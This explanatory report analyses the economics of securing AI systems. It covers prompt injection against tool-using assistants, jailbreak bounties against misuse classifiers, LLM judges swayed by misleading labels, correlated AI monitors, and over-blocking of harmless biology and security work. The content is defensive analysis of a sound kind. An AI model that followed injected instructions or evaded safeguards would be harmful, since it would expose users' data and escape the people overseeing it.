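The clearest result is that people tended to repeat a choice after a successful defence and change it after a failure. A random choice among six nodes would repeat the previous one 17% of the time. After a success, players with forecasts chose the same node again 36% of the time, and those without did so 27% of the time. After a failure, the rates fell to 13% and 8%. The automated defenders showed no comparable pattern. An attacker who noticed this habit could avoid the node a person had just guarded if the defence had succeeded, and attack that node if it had failed. The airport police wanted a computer to remove this kind of predictability.

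Malacaria and Zhang (2026), in *Structured but Fragile*, asked four language models (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok) to choose security controls within a budget. The test used seven attack graphs with 6 to 30 nodes, representing threats such as ransomware and the theft of payment-card data. Each graph had three or four budgets, making 27 problems in total. The aim was to minimise the attacker's chance of success along their best remaining path.

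That aim accounts for displacement. Suppose one path into a network succeeds 80% of the time and another 50%. A control that halves the first path's success rate lowers it to 40%, but the attacker then takes the other path, so the overall risk falls only to 50%. A second control on the first path would not reduce that risk further.

Malacaria and Zhang compared the language models' plans with the best solution to the game, which a specialised program calculated. The models came close to it on four of the smaller graphs but fell clearly short on the larger ones. The comparison isn't quite even, because the models received only ratings such as "high" or "medium" for each control, while the program used numbers assigned to those ratings. The program's solution is also the best only if those numbers are right, and nobody has checked them against real attacks.

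The language models were less dependable when they judged plans. The same four models rated eight anonymous plans for each problem, and Malacaria and Zhang converted the ratings to scores from 1 to 6. The game's optimal plan averaged highest, at 4.82, and a deliberately poor plan averaged lowest, at 1.76. When Malacaria and Zhang labelled the poor plan "optimal defender", its average rose to 3.44, and in 26% of cases it scored higher than the optimal plan had without a label. When they also asked for numerical scores and left out the instruction to judge by risk reduction, the poor plan scored higher in 71% of cases.

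The judges also failed to recognise good plans on complicated graphs. Claude's plans were the closest to the optimum of any language model's, but the judges gave them the lowest average rating of the four. When the judges no longer saw the graph or the names of the controls, they gave the highest rating, 5.42, to plans that bought the controls with the best individual ratings. Cox found the same mistake in priority lists, where each purchase is judged separately.

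Malacaria and Zhang used models that their developers have since replaced, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6, and newer ones may be harder to mislead. A defender can avoid much of the problem by removing names and labels from the plans, showing the model the whole graph, and using a conventional program for the final calculation. The language models were fairly good at writing such programs. On 36 randomly generated graphs with up to 90 nodes, every program that finished found the best solution, although Gemini's ran out of time on seven graphs and ChatGPT's on one. The specialised program typically solves graphs with 20,000 nodes in less than four minutes.

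## Dividing money between testing and repair of a deployed AI system

A company that runs an AI system can spend its security budget on finding flaws before attackers do, or on responding faster after an attacker gets in. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) calculates how much to spend on each. The model is another Stackelberg game, but here the attacker chooses how hard to search for a flaw rather than which target to strike.

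One example is an assistant that reads documents and uses tools for its user. An attacker can hide instructions in a document, and the assistant may follow them and disclose private information. The company can test for such attacks, using automated tests or human red teams, and fix the weaknesses it finds. It can also pay for an incident team that shuts attacks down quickly.

### A race to find the same flaw

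In the model, an attacker and a defender race to find one flaw. The defender finds and removes it at the discovery rate m, so at a rate of 2 per month this takes half a month on average. If the attacker finds it first, the system stays compromised until the defender repairs it, which takes 1/μ on average, where μ is the repair rate.

The attacker chooses an amount of effort, a. Each unit of effort costs c and adds r to the attacker's own discovery rate. While a compromise lasts, the attacker gains v per month. The attacker wins the race with probability ra/(ra + m), so the expected profit is

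(v/μ) × ra/(ra + m) − ca

The attacker adds effort until another unit brings in only what it costs, which happens when

(ra + m)² = vrm/(cμ)

Let θ = vr/c, the attacker's value times search productivity, divided by search cost. Then ra + m = √(θm/μ). The defender wins the race with probability m/(ra + m), which equals √(mμ/θ), and the probability of compromise is therefore

1 − √(mμ/θ)

The condition for deterrence is mμ ≥ θ. Even the first unit of effort then costs the attacker more than it brings in, so the attacker doesn't search at all.

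Faster repair lowers the probability of compromise only because attackers put in less effort when they expect to lose access sooner. An attacker who ignored the repair rate would break in just as often as before.

Making an AI system more useful can make attacks harder to deter by raising v, the system's value as a target. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) says that Atlas, a web browser with a built-in AI agent, becomes a more valuable target as it does more for its users.

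Attackers may also respond to better testing by searching harder. If θ is 4 and μ is 1, raising m from 0.25 to 1 increases the attacker's best effort from 0.75 to 1 but lowers the probability of compromise from 75% to 50%. A rise in attempted attacks therefore doesn't mean that the testing has failed.

### Buying nothing, one, both or deterrence

The paper's main example has θ = 4, a loss of 8 per unit of time and baseline rates of 1. The units are abstract, but if time is measured in months and money in tens of thousands of dollars, an open compromise costs the defender $80,000 a month. If the defender buys nothing extra, the probability of compromise is 1/2 and a compromise lasts a month on average, so for each flaw the two sides race to find, the expected compromise time is half a month and the expected loss is $40,000.

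Majumdar and Chavan calculate the best plan when raising the discovery rate by 1 costs 1.5 and raising the repair rate by 1 costs 2, or $15,000 and $20,000 in these units. The other rows of the table show the results of their formulas at different prices.

| Discovery price | Repair price | Best purchase | m | μ | Chance of compromise | Expected time (months) | Spending plus loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
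| $30,000 | $80,000 | Nothing | 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.500 | $40,000 |
| $15,000 | $80,000 | Discovery | 1.778 | 1 | 33% | 0.333 | $38,300 |
| $30,000 | $20,000 | Repair | 1 | 1.648 | 36% | 0.217 | $30,300 |
| $15,000 | $20,000 | Both | 1.089 | 1.633 | 33% | 0.204 | $30,300 |
| $9,000 | $20,000 | Deterrence | 2.981 | 1.342 | 0% | 0 | $24,700 |

The defender does best to buy no additional testing or repair when discovery costs at least $20,000 and repair at least $60,000. The best spending is also zero over some range in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, but here the defender still has the testing and repair it started with.

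At $15,000 and $20,000, the defender buys both discovery and repair, and attacks continue. Almost all the benefit comes from repair. Compared with the best plan, buying only repair would leave the defender about $25 worse off, while buying only discovery would leave them about $8,000 worse off.

Deterrence is also possible at those prices, but it costs more than it saves. The cheapest way to deter the attacker, by reaching mμ = 4, costs $34,300. The best plan totals $30,300, made up of $14,000 in spending and $16,300 in expected loss. Deterrence becomes the best choice only if discovery costs $10,000 or less, or repair costs $2,500 or less. Unlike in the Gordon–Loeb model, a finite sum can remove the risk completely here, because the attacker gives up.

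### Why cheaper repair may not make compromises rarer

Suppose discovery still costs $15,000 and the price of repair falls from $40,000 to $20,000. The defender raises μ from 1.15 to 1.63 and cuts m from 1.54 to 1.09. The probability of compromise stays at exactly 1/3. The average compromise shortens from 0.87 to 0.61 months, so the expected compromise time falls from 0.289 to 0.204 months.

The probability of compromise and the value of further discovery both depend on m and μ only through their product, mμ. The defender buys discovery until the next unit saves only what it costs. When cheaper repair raises μ, the last units of discovery save less than they cost, so the defender cuts m until mμ returns to its earlier value, which leaves the probability of compromise unchanged.

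This stops when m falls to its baseline and the defender has no discovery spending left to cut, which in the example happens when repair costs about $16,900. Below that price, compromises become rarer as well as shorter. A security chief who reports only the number of incidents could therefore miss most of the benefit of better repair.

Majumdar and Chavan also vary the attacker's search cost, keeping discovery at $6,000 and repair at $12,000. When a unit of search effort costs $1,250, the defender should put all the extra money into repair, which brings its total cost to $41,000, compared with $65,700 for a defender who can buy only discovery. At $6,000 per unit of effort, deterrence becomes worthwhile, and at $40,000 the baseline defences already deter the attacker. If AI makes searching for flaws much cheaper, this result favours repair, at least where damage builds up over time.

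### When repeated testing can cover every attack

A deployed AI system has many flaws, and a repair can fail or later be undone. Majumdar and Chavan's coverage theorem gives conditions under which the defence covers every possible attack after a finite number of rounds of testing and repair, with probability 1. The number of possible attacks must be finite, and in every round the testers must have at least some minimum chance of finding each attack that still works. Every repair must succeed before the next round, and later updates must never undo it.

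If there are N attacks and the minimum chance of finding each one is ε per round, the probability that any remain after t rounds is at most

N(1 − ε)^t

If there are 1,000 possible attacks and each round of testing has a 1% chance of finding any given one, about 990 rounds are enough to be 95% sure of finding them all. A million attacks would need only about 1,680 rounds. Halving the chance of finding each attack roughly doubles the number of rounds, so a few attacks that testers almost never find can require more testing than a large number of easy ones.

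Repairs that stop a whole family of attacks also save a lot of time. Suppose 1,000 attacks fall into 50 families of equal size, and each round tests one attack picked at random from all 1,000. If each repair stops only the attack tested, stopping all of them takes about 7,500 rounds on average. If each repair stops the whole family, the average falls to about 225. This favours repairs such as withdrawing a tool permission over blocking a single prompt.

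The assumption that repairs work is hard to meet. AI systems often give different answers to the same input, so one successful retest is weak evidence that a repair worked. If an attack still succeeds 10% of the time, a single retest will miss it 90% of the time, and it takes 29 retests to bring the chance of missing it below 5%. The theorem can allow for repairs that sometimes fail, as long as they don't damage earlier repairs, but the process takes longer.

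Repairs may not last, because further training can weaken a model's safeguards. Majumdar and Chavan suggest that a defender keep a growing list of known attacks and test every update against all of them. The tests should also include harmless requests that the system must accept, since otherwise a filter that blocked everything would pass. Majumdar and Chavan built a small version for input filters, in which a program checks the result.

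OpenAI repeatedly tests and repairs Atlas, using an automated attacker that finds exploits through reinforcement learning and engineers who patch them. But the attack surface of such a product keeps growing. A longer context window, which lets a model read more text at once, allows attacks that were previously too long to fit. New tools and permissions also allow new attacks.

If the attack surface keeps growing, the theorem guarantees that the defender will eventually stop any given attack, but there may never be a day when all of them are stopped. For example, a defender might fix one attack a day and eventually reach each one, but if the product gains two new ones a day, the number still open keeps growing. An attacker needs only one open attack, so this guarantee is little help in estimating the risk on a particular day.

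### When detection pushes attackers towards irreversible damage

In Majumdar and Chavan's model, losses build up for as long as a compromise lasts. But some attacks do all their damage at once, so faster repair doesn't reduce the loss. Nagaraj and Lee (2026) study such attacks on financial firms that use AI agents in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. Both work in the Federal Reserve System but write in a personal capacity.

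The budget is divided between detection and prevention. Detection means monitoring the agents and responding when something goes wrong. Prevention means removing an agent's ability to do irreversible damage, for instance by setting a hard limit on its trades or withholding permission to make certain payments.

The attacker divides a fixed amount of effort between attacks the defender can detect and irreversible attacks the defender can't. Spending more on detection makes detectable attacks less rewarding, so the attacker shifts effort to the undetectable ones. In one of Nagaraj and Lee's examples, the share of effort going into undetectable attacks rises from 14% to almost 100% as detection spending grows, and the harm from them rises from 0.15 to 0.40.

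With a budget B, of which S goes to detection, total risk is

b₀e^(−S) + λ(1 + δS)e^(−2(B − S))

The first term is reversible harm, which starts at b₀ and falls with detection. The second is irreversible harm, which grows with the attacker's capability λ and falls with prevention. δ measures how strongly detection pushes attackers towards irreversible harm.

Spending the whole budget on prevention is best if the first dollar moved to detection would not lower total risk. This is the case when λ is at or above the threshold

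λ* = b₀e^(2B) / (2 + δ)

As attackers become more capable, money should therefore move from detection to prevention until none is left for detection. A larger δ lowers the threshold, and a larger budget raises it.

When B, b₀ and δ all equal 1, the capability threshold is 2.463. At a capability of 1, the best plan spends about a quarter of the budget on detection. At 1.5 times the threshold, spending the whole budget on prevention gives a total risk of 1.50, compared with 2.65 for an even split.

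Attacker deflection explains only part of this result. Without it, δ is zero and the threshold in the example rises to 3.69, but a sufficiently capable attacker still makes detection worthless. This follows from the assumption that detection can't stop any irreversible harm. The assumption is reasonable for a payment that settles instantly. It is less clearly reasonable for one that a bank holds for an hour while someone checks it, although Nagaraj and Lee would count many such checks as prevention.

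It also matters that the attacker's total effort is fixed. An attacker who can give up, as in Majumdar and Chavan's game, might respond to better detection by attacking less overall. Criminals looking for profit may behave this way, but a state that wants to disrupt a payment system may look for another way in.

A company can use both models if it separates its assets by how quickly damage occurs. A hijacked customer-service agent that gives out bad advice does more harm the longer it runs, so fast repair is valuable. Repair can't undo the copying of a customer database, so money is better spent on finding the flaw before an attacker does or on limiting what the agent can read.

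Companies that buy detection should avoid relying on many copies of one AI monitor, because the copies share blind spots. Nagaraj and Lee measure this by the correlation between the monitors' errors. At a correlation of 0.3, averaging ten monitors reduces the error variance to 37% of a single monitor's, averaging a hundred reduces it only to 31%, and no number of copies can bring it below 30%.

Firms also underspend on prevention because other firms share the benefit. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulated network of 200 firms, requiring each firm to buy the amount of prevention best for the group lowers expected harm by 39%.

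### What real data could supply

Nobody has calibrated either model to real attacks. Majumdar and Chavan's simulation produced a compromise rate of 33.4% where their formula predicted 33.3%, but the simulation drew its random waiting times from the same model. The agreement therefore confirms the mathematics but not the model's assumptions about how real attackers behave.

Repair times are the easiest of the missing numbers to collect. Cobalt's *The AI Pentesting Pulse* reports on the company's penetration tests, in which hired testers attack a client's systems. Clients fixed 38.4% of high-risk flaws in AI systems, compared with 77.3% of those in APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange data. The median time to fix an AI flaw rose from 19 days in 2025 to 36 days in 2026. Cobalt, which sells such tests, argues that the increase is a good sign because teams have moved from easy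 repairs to harder ones.

A median of 36 days would correspond to a repair rate of about 0.6 per month, but that would be too optimistic because the median covers only flaws that clients fixed, and they left more than 60% open. Testers also found these flaws before any known attack, so the figures describe removal, the second half of m (the discovery and removal of a flaw). They are weaker evidence about μ, the speed of repair after a compromise.

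Developers can sometimes repair flaws quickly. OpenAI reports that CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI, found a chain of flaws in ChatGPT Agent that let an attack succeed about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The security company Aurascape reported a different flaw in August 2025, which OpenAI patched within two weeks. Companies tend to publicise their quick repairs, so these cases probably make repair look faster than it usually is.

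A firm that uses someone else's model may be unable to buy faster repair at any price. SC Media reports that users of a generative model depend entirely on its provider for fixes. Cobalt, in a release on Business Wire, attributes the low repair rate largely to problems inside the models. In the main example, a defender limited to the baseline repair rate has a total cost of $38,300 instead of $30,300. Such a firm may still be able to limit the damage by disconnecting the model from its tools and data.

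Red-team results could help estimate the discovery rate if testers recorded their hours as well as their successes. According to VentureBeat, 16 specialists made 110 attempts to attack ChatGPT Agent before its release, and 16 attempts (about 15%) exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. That success rate doesn't show how long each attempt took or how many flaws the testers missed.

Testing by two independent teams can give a rough estimate of how many flaws remain undiscovered. If one team finds 20 flaws, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. Together the teams have found 25, so about five remain undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy flaws.

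The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that its experts needed about 40 times as much effort to find a universal jailbreak in one of two models released six months apart as in the other. A universal jailbreak is a technique that overrides a model's safeguards across many kinds of harmful request. An attacker's search productivity would be 40 times lower on the harder model, and θ would fall by the same factor. But if the defender's testers also need 40 times the effort, m falls just as much and mμ/θ doesn't change. The race lasts longer, but the attacker is as likely to win it as before. A company therefore needs to know how quickly its testers find flaws relative to attackers, not only how hard the flaws are to find.

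Estimates of search cost are also starting to appear. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tested how much an attacker would have to spend to make four leading models reliably help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that this took less than $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the testers did not succeed with Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The same kind of test could estimate the cost of hijacking a company's own agent.

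The attacker's gain, v, is harder to estimate, and past incidents can mislead. Nagaraj and Lee point out that most recorded attacks come from criminals who want money and avoid targets that would provoke a strong response. An attacker who wants to bring down a shared financial service may leave no record until the attack happens. Past incidents may be enough to set a budget against ordinary fraud, but for the largest losses Nagaraj and Lee recommend imagining a disaster and working backwards to the attack that could cause it.

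## Paying for misuse safeguards on a released model

Misuse safeguards are meant to keep customers from using a model to help make a weapon or carry out a cyberattack, whereas testing and repair protect the system from people who break into it. Developers such as Anthropic use classifiers, which are models that read requests and answers and block the dangerous ones.

Classifiers use computing power, and they sometimes block harmless requests, which annoys paying customers. Anthropic has published figures for both drawbacks and for how well its classifiers withstand attack.

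### Anthropic's classifiers in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic trains its "constitutional classifiers" on artificial conversations generated from a list of rules called a constitution. Under these rules, Claude, Anthropic's model, may help with college chemistry homework but not with making the chemicals that the Chemical Weapons Convention restricts most tightly. The rules also cover biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

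The first version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers used one classifier to check the request and another to check the answer. The second uses a single classifier that reads the answer together with the request, which makes harmful content easier to recognise. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares the two versions, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the second in detail.

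| | First version (2025) | Second version (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing | 23.7% | About 1% |
| Harmless requests refused | 0.38% more than before | 0.05% |
| Test result | Success rate of attacks fell from 86% to 4.4% | Human testers found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts |

The test results aren't directly comparable. The first version's results come from 10,000 artificial attacks, according to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on AI chips that summarises how developers screen traffic. Human testers had spent thousands of hours on an earlier prototype, which refused too many harmless requests to be practical, according to Anthropic's 2025 announcement of *Constitutional Classifiers*. The 23.7% figure for computing is also an estimate, which *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) derives from the average length of 1,000 real exchanges.

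### Two-stage screening

Much of the saving comes from screening in two stages. A cheap check looks at every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a thorough check. Suppose the cheap check adds 1% to the computing bill, and the thorough one would add 20% if it read everything. If the cheap check passes on 5% of the traffic, the total is

1% + 5% × 20% = 2%

Two stages can also reduce wrong refusals, because the system refuses a request only if both checks flag it. Suppose 100 of a million requests are harmful, and a cheap first check flags 95 of them along with about 50,000 harmless ones. If a more thorough second check then blocks 95% of the harmful requests it sees and 1% of the harmless ones, the system blocks 90 harmful requests and 500 harmless ones. It refuses only 0.05% of harmless requests, but they make up 85% of what it blocks. A harmful request also gets through if either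 check misses it, so the system stops 90% of harmful requests, although each check alone would stop 95%. Developers therefore set the cheap check to flag too much rather than too little.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to a 2001 method for finding objects in images, in which a quick test rejected the vast majority of candidates.

Anthropic's first two-stage design ran a light check on all traffic and a thorough check on about 10% of it. The light check used about a third as much compute as the thorough one each time it ran, but because it ran on everything, it accounted for 77% of the total compute. Making the first check lighter could therefore save more than sending less traffic to the second. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the first check with a probe, a simple formula that reuses numbers the model already calculates while writing an answer. For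 a mid-sized model, they estimate that a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token (a word or part of a word), compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. In a month of live traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% to the second check.

A probe and a separate classifier also tend to make different mistakes, so together they stop more attacks than two separate classifiers do.

### What the human tests show

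Cunningham and colleagues offered rewards to people who could get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. They called a weakness high-risk if one method worked on more than five of the eight.

| Design | Computing cost (first version = 100) | Attempts | High-risk weaknesses | Live requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version, rebuilt | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
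| Two stages | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The cost has clearly fallen by a large amount, but refusals have fallen by less than the 87% that Anthropic reports. The latest design refuses about a third fewer requests than the rebuilt first version.

The evidence on robustness is thinner. Testers would have had a 12% chance of finding no more than one weakness in 198,000 attempts even if the latest design had been as weak as the first, and a 48% chance if it had been only as strong as the two-stage design without a probe. But they found 8 weaknesses in 993,000 attempts on the three newer designs combined, less than half the first version's rate, so the new approach probably helped.

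No tester found a method that made the latest design answer all eight questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. But experts outside the reward programme, using automated tools and much effort, found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage design without a probe. A developer worried about well-funded attackers should therefore not take a reward programme's failure to find a universal jailbreak as proof of safety.

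An attack that gets past the safeguards may also make the model's answers worse. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two methods of evading classifiers, Claude's accuracy on a difficult science test fell from 74% to 32% with one and 49% with the other. They expect attackers to find methods that degrade the answers less.

### When a classifier pays for itself

Suppose a developer spends $50m a month on computing to answer 500 million requests, and each wrong refusal costs it $1 in lost business. Without a classifier, misuse would cause an expected loss of $5m a month. A classifier would prevent 90% of that, or $4.5m, as long as the people it blocks can't get the same help elsewhere.

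| Monthly cost | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing | $11.85m | $0.50m |
| Wrong refusals | $1.90m | $0.25m |
| Total | $13.75m | $0.75m |

The first version would cost three times what it saves, while the second saves $6 for every dollar.

The developer may still not want to buy the classifier. If outsiders bear nine-tenths of the loss, it saves the developer only $0.45m a month and costs $0.75m. Governments can change this calculation, because a developer that could lose sales over a weak safeguard has a commercial reason to pay for a better one. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a jailbreak technique prompted US export controls in 2026. When the two models returned in July, Fable 5 had a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases.

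Wrong refusals are a bigger problem in fields where harmless and harmful requests look alike. In August, Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, although the model still blocks work in areas such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). The French article *Les chercheurs en cybersécurité sont mécontents des mesures de sécurité* describes complaints from security researchers that the same model blocks tasks as simple as analysing code. The 0.05% refusal rate comes from weapons classifiers on an older model, so a developer budgeting for a cybersecurity classifier shouldn't assume it will refuse as little.

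### How long before attackers can switch models

If blocked attackers switch to another model that helps them just as well, the classifier saves nothing. In the example, it breaks even when five out of six blocked attackers switch. Some can switch immediately, because two of the leading closed models that FAR.AI tested were cheap to jailbreak.

Once an open-weight model catches up with closed models, more attackers can switch to it. The delay between a capability appearing in a closed model and in an open-weight one is called the lead time. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that the switch matters because classifiers, monitoring and account bans all require control over access, which a developer gives up when it publishes the weights. Users can also often undo the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests.

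Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measures lead time in general ability as the time between the release of the first publicly available closed model with at least the same score and the release of the open model's weights. Epoch AI, a research organisation, averages the gap on its own index of general ability, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data on the length of tasks AI models can complete. AISI tests hacking skills directly, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version of Epoch AI's index restricted to cybersecurity.

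| Estimate | Ability measured | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, best open-weight model (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | General | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December 2026 |
| Raschka, best US open-weight model (Amazon Ergo) | General | 175 days at release, 177 days on 3 December 2026 |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | General | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
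| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The last two rows are the most relevant to a classifier that blocks help with cyberattacks. AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap seems to have shrunk since. Its lower figure comes from short tasks and its higher one from long simulated attacks, which it treats as weaker evidence because it ran fewer of them. Both hacking estimates predate the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, so the current gap may be smaller. AISI also warns that its results don't apply to other abilities, such as helping with biological weapons.

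Estimates of lead time also depend on the choice of benchmark. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of 4 to 6 months on public ones but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can tune their models to public benchmarks, deliberately or not, so estimates based on them may be too short.

In the running example, a year of screening costs $9m, and the classifier saves $4.5m a month until an equally capable open-weight model appears. The classifier therefore needs a lead time of at least two months to pay for itself. A lead of 64 days, as with Kimi K3.1 Pro, would barely be enough, while four to seven months would bring gross savings of $18m to $31.5m.

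For some attacks there is no lead time left, because attackers don't need the strongest model and open-weight models are already good enough. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, shows that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 per exploit. A classifier on a stronger closed model does little to prevent such attacks.

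### Removing dangerous material from an open-weight model

The developer of an open-weight model can't screen what people do with their copies, so it has to act before release. In *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, Constantin (2026) describes how the Chinese company Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot then compared models on its own test of exploiting real software flaws.

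| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but cancelled only about a sixth of its improvement over Kimi K3. They affect attackers even less, because attackers can download DeepSeek's model instead. The best of these open-weight models now solves 85.7% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% if Moonshot had not made the cuts. This is consistent with Moonshot's aim of not pushing the limits of what freely available models can do.

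The method adds nothing to the cost of running the model, which still seems usable for ordinary work. On a test of coding agents, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7%, less than a point behind Claude Opus 5.5. Someone with suitable data could still try to train the missing skills back in.

### Access for vetted defenders

A classifier that blocks all help with hacking also blocks the people who protect hospitals and banks, since they need to know how attackers could exploit a flaw. A developer can instead check who its customers are and give vetted defenders access that it denies to the public.

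Suppose 20,000 defenders would each lose $500 a year if the model refused them, or $10m in total. Vetting them costs $50 each, or $1m in total. If every impostor who passes the check causes $100,000 of damage, vetting is cheaper than refusing everyone as long as fewer than 90 get through. A developer can keep that number down by logging what vetted customers do and withdrawing access from anyone who misuses the model.

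Anthropic pairs a public model with a restricted one and runs trusted-access programmes. *Anthropic's safety story is getting harder to trust* (claudenews, 2026), an anonymous commentary, reports that the company describes the two models as technically identical. If so, the programmes don't require a second model, and the main expense is deciding whom to admit. The commentary's objection is that outsiders have to take this internal system of tiers on faith.

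Early access for selected customers is a looser arrangement. Google DeepMind gave partners its Gemini 4 Argon model on 30 September 2026 and released it publicly on 13 October (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). This 13-day head start is short compared with the weeks many organisations need to repair a flaw.

Vetted access also makes the lead time more useful. AISI describes the months before open-weight models catch up as a window in which defenders with access to the best closed models can prepare. A classifier alone only postpones attacks, but defenders who can use the model in the meantime may find and fix the flaws that attackers would have exploited.

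Small organisations may struggle to pass a vetting process designed for large companies, and some defenders will prefer a model that nobody can withdraw. Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, used one of them, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself during a breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

### Speed and coverage

The main argument for safeguards is that they act at the source and cover every customer the day the developer switches them on, whereas protecting the targets means changing the systems of thousands of separate organisations. Papadatos, of SaferAI, points out that a ransomware group can change tactics within a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, favours openness instead, arguing that a system that stops one attack can be used to stop millions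 more. Papadatos considers this overstated. Delangue's claim is compatible with Papadatos's point about hospitals, because a shared defence can be very effective once installed and still arrive too late for many of them.

Each safeguard covers only one supplier's models, so a blocked attacker can turn to another model or a stolen copy. This is a good reason not to rely on classifiers alone, but a lead time of a few months still has some value, because it starts again with each new closed model.

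Suppose that, as models improve, monthly losses from AI-assisted attacks would grow by $2m every month. If all the leading closed models have effective safeguards and open-weight models stay four months behind, attackers get each new capability four months later, and monthly losses are $8m lower than they would be without safeguards. If one leading developer leaves its model unprotected, attackers can use that model, which may eliminate the whole saving. Each developer's spending on safeguards is therefore worth much more when its closest competitors spend too, which is an argument for common minimum standards.

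## Deciding how strongly to guard model weights

A developer can improve a classifier after someone gets past it but can't recall a stolen model, which the thief can run without any of the developer's safeguards. If the thief publishes the weights, anyone else can do the same.

RAND, a US research organisation, says in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that weights deserve special attention because they combine the results of expensive computing, data and research in a single asset. Training reportedly cost $78m for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200m for Google's Gemini Ultra, whereas running a model of that period cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens. Someone who steals the weights therefore avoids almost all of the expense. Weights are also easier to guard than a model's design, which an engineer can memorise. Weights can fill terabytes of storage, and most people who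 work with a model don't need to read the whole file.

### Five kinds of attacker and five security levels

RAND interviewed more than 30 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry. It divided attackers into five classes by their resources and skill and defined a security level (SL) to stop each class. Every level includes the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the added measures |
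|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, untargeted attacks | Multifactor login, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Interfaces that make copying difficult, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four layers |
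| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, eight layers |

These are judgements about what a security level can "likely" stop, and the claim for SL5 is even weaker. In 2024, RAND thought SL5 could not be achieved with existing products and would require help from national security agencies.

The security levels are based on a list of 38 methods of stealing weights, in nine groups. The methods range from exploiting unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery, compromised suppliers, signals leaking from equipment, and armed break-ins. Experts rated how feasible each method was for each class of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5. RAND assigned a countermeasure to the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for the method it counters. Eight methods were probably infeasible for the three weaker classes but feasible for states,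 so a company that has planned only for criminals may have no defence against those eight.

The scores describe one operation against an average technology company. Repeated attempts raise the risk. If each operation has a 2% chance of success and ten take place in a year, the chance that at least one succeeds is 18%.

Completely blocking one method of stealing model weights may reduce the risk of theft less than making several methods harder. Suppose a thief tries stolen passwords, a bribed employee and a compromised supplier, each with an independent 20% chance of success. The chance of theft is 49%. Eliminating one method lowers it to 36%, while halving each method's chance of success lowers it to 27%.

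Each added layer of security makes model weights harder to steal, because a thief has to get through all of them. If a state has a 50% chance of defeating each layer, its chance of success is 25% with two layers, 6% with four and 0.4% with eight. These figures hold only if the layers are independent. If one administrator can switch off all eight, bribing that person defeats them all.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but they disagreed about defending against the most capable attackers. Some thought SL3 measures were enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Some also insisted that at most a few dozen people should have access to the weights, while others considered cutting access that far unnecessary or impractical.

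### What SL5 would require

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, is working out how to achieve the highest security level. Its first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), is meant to defend against an attack comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1bn.

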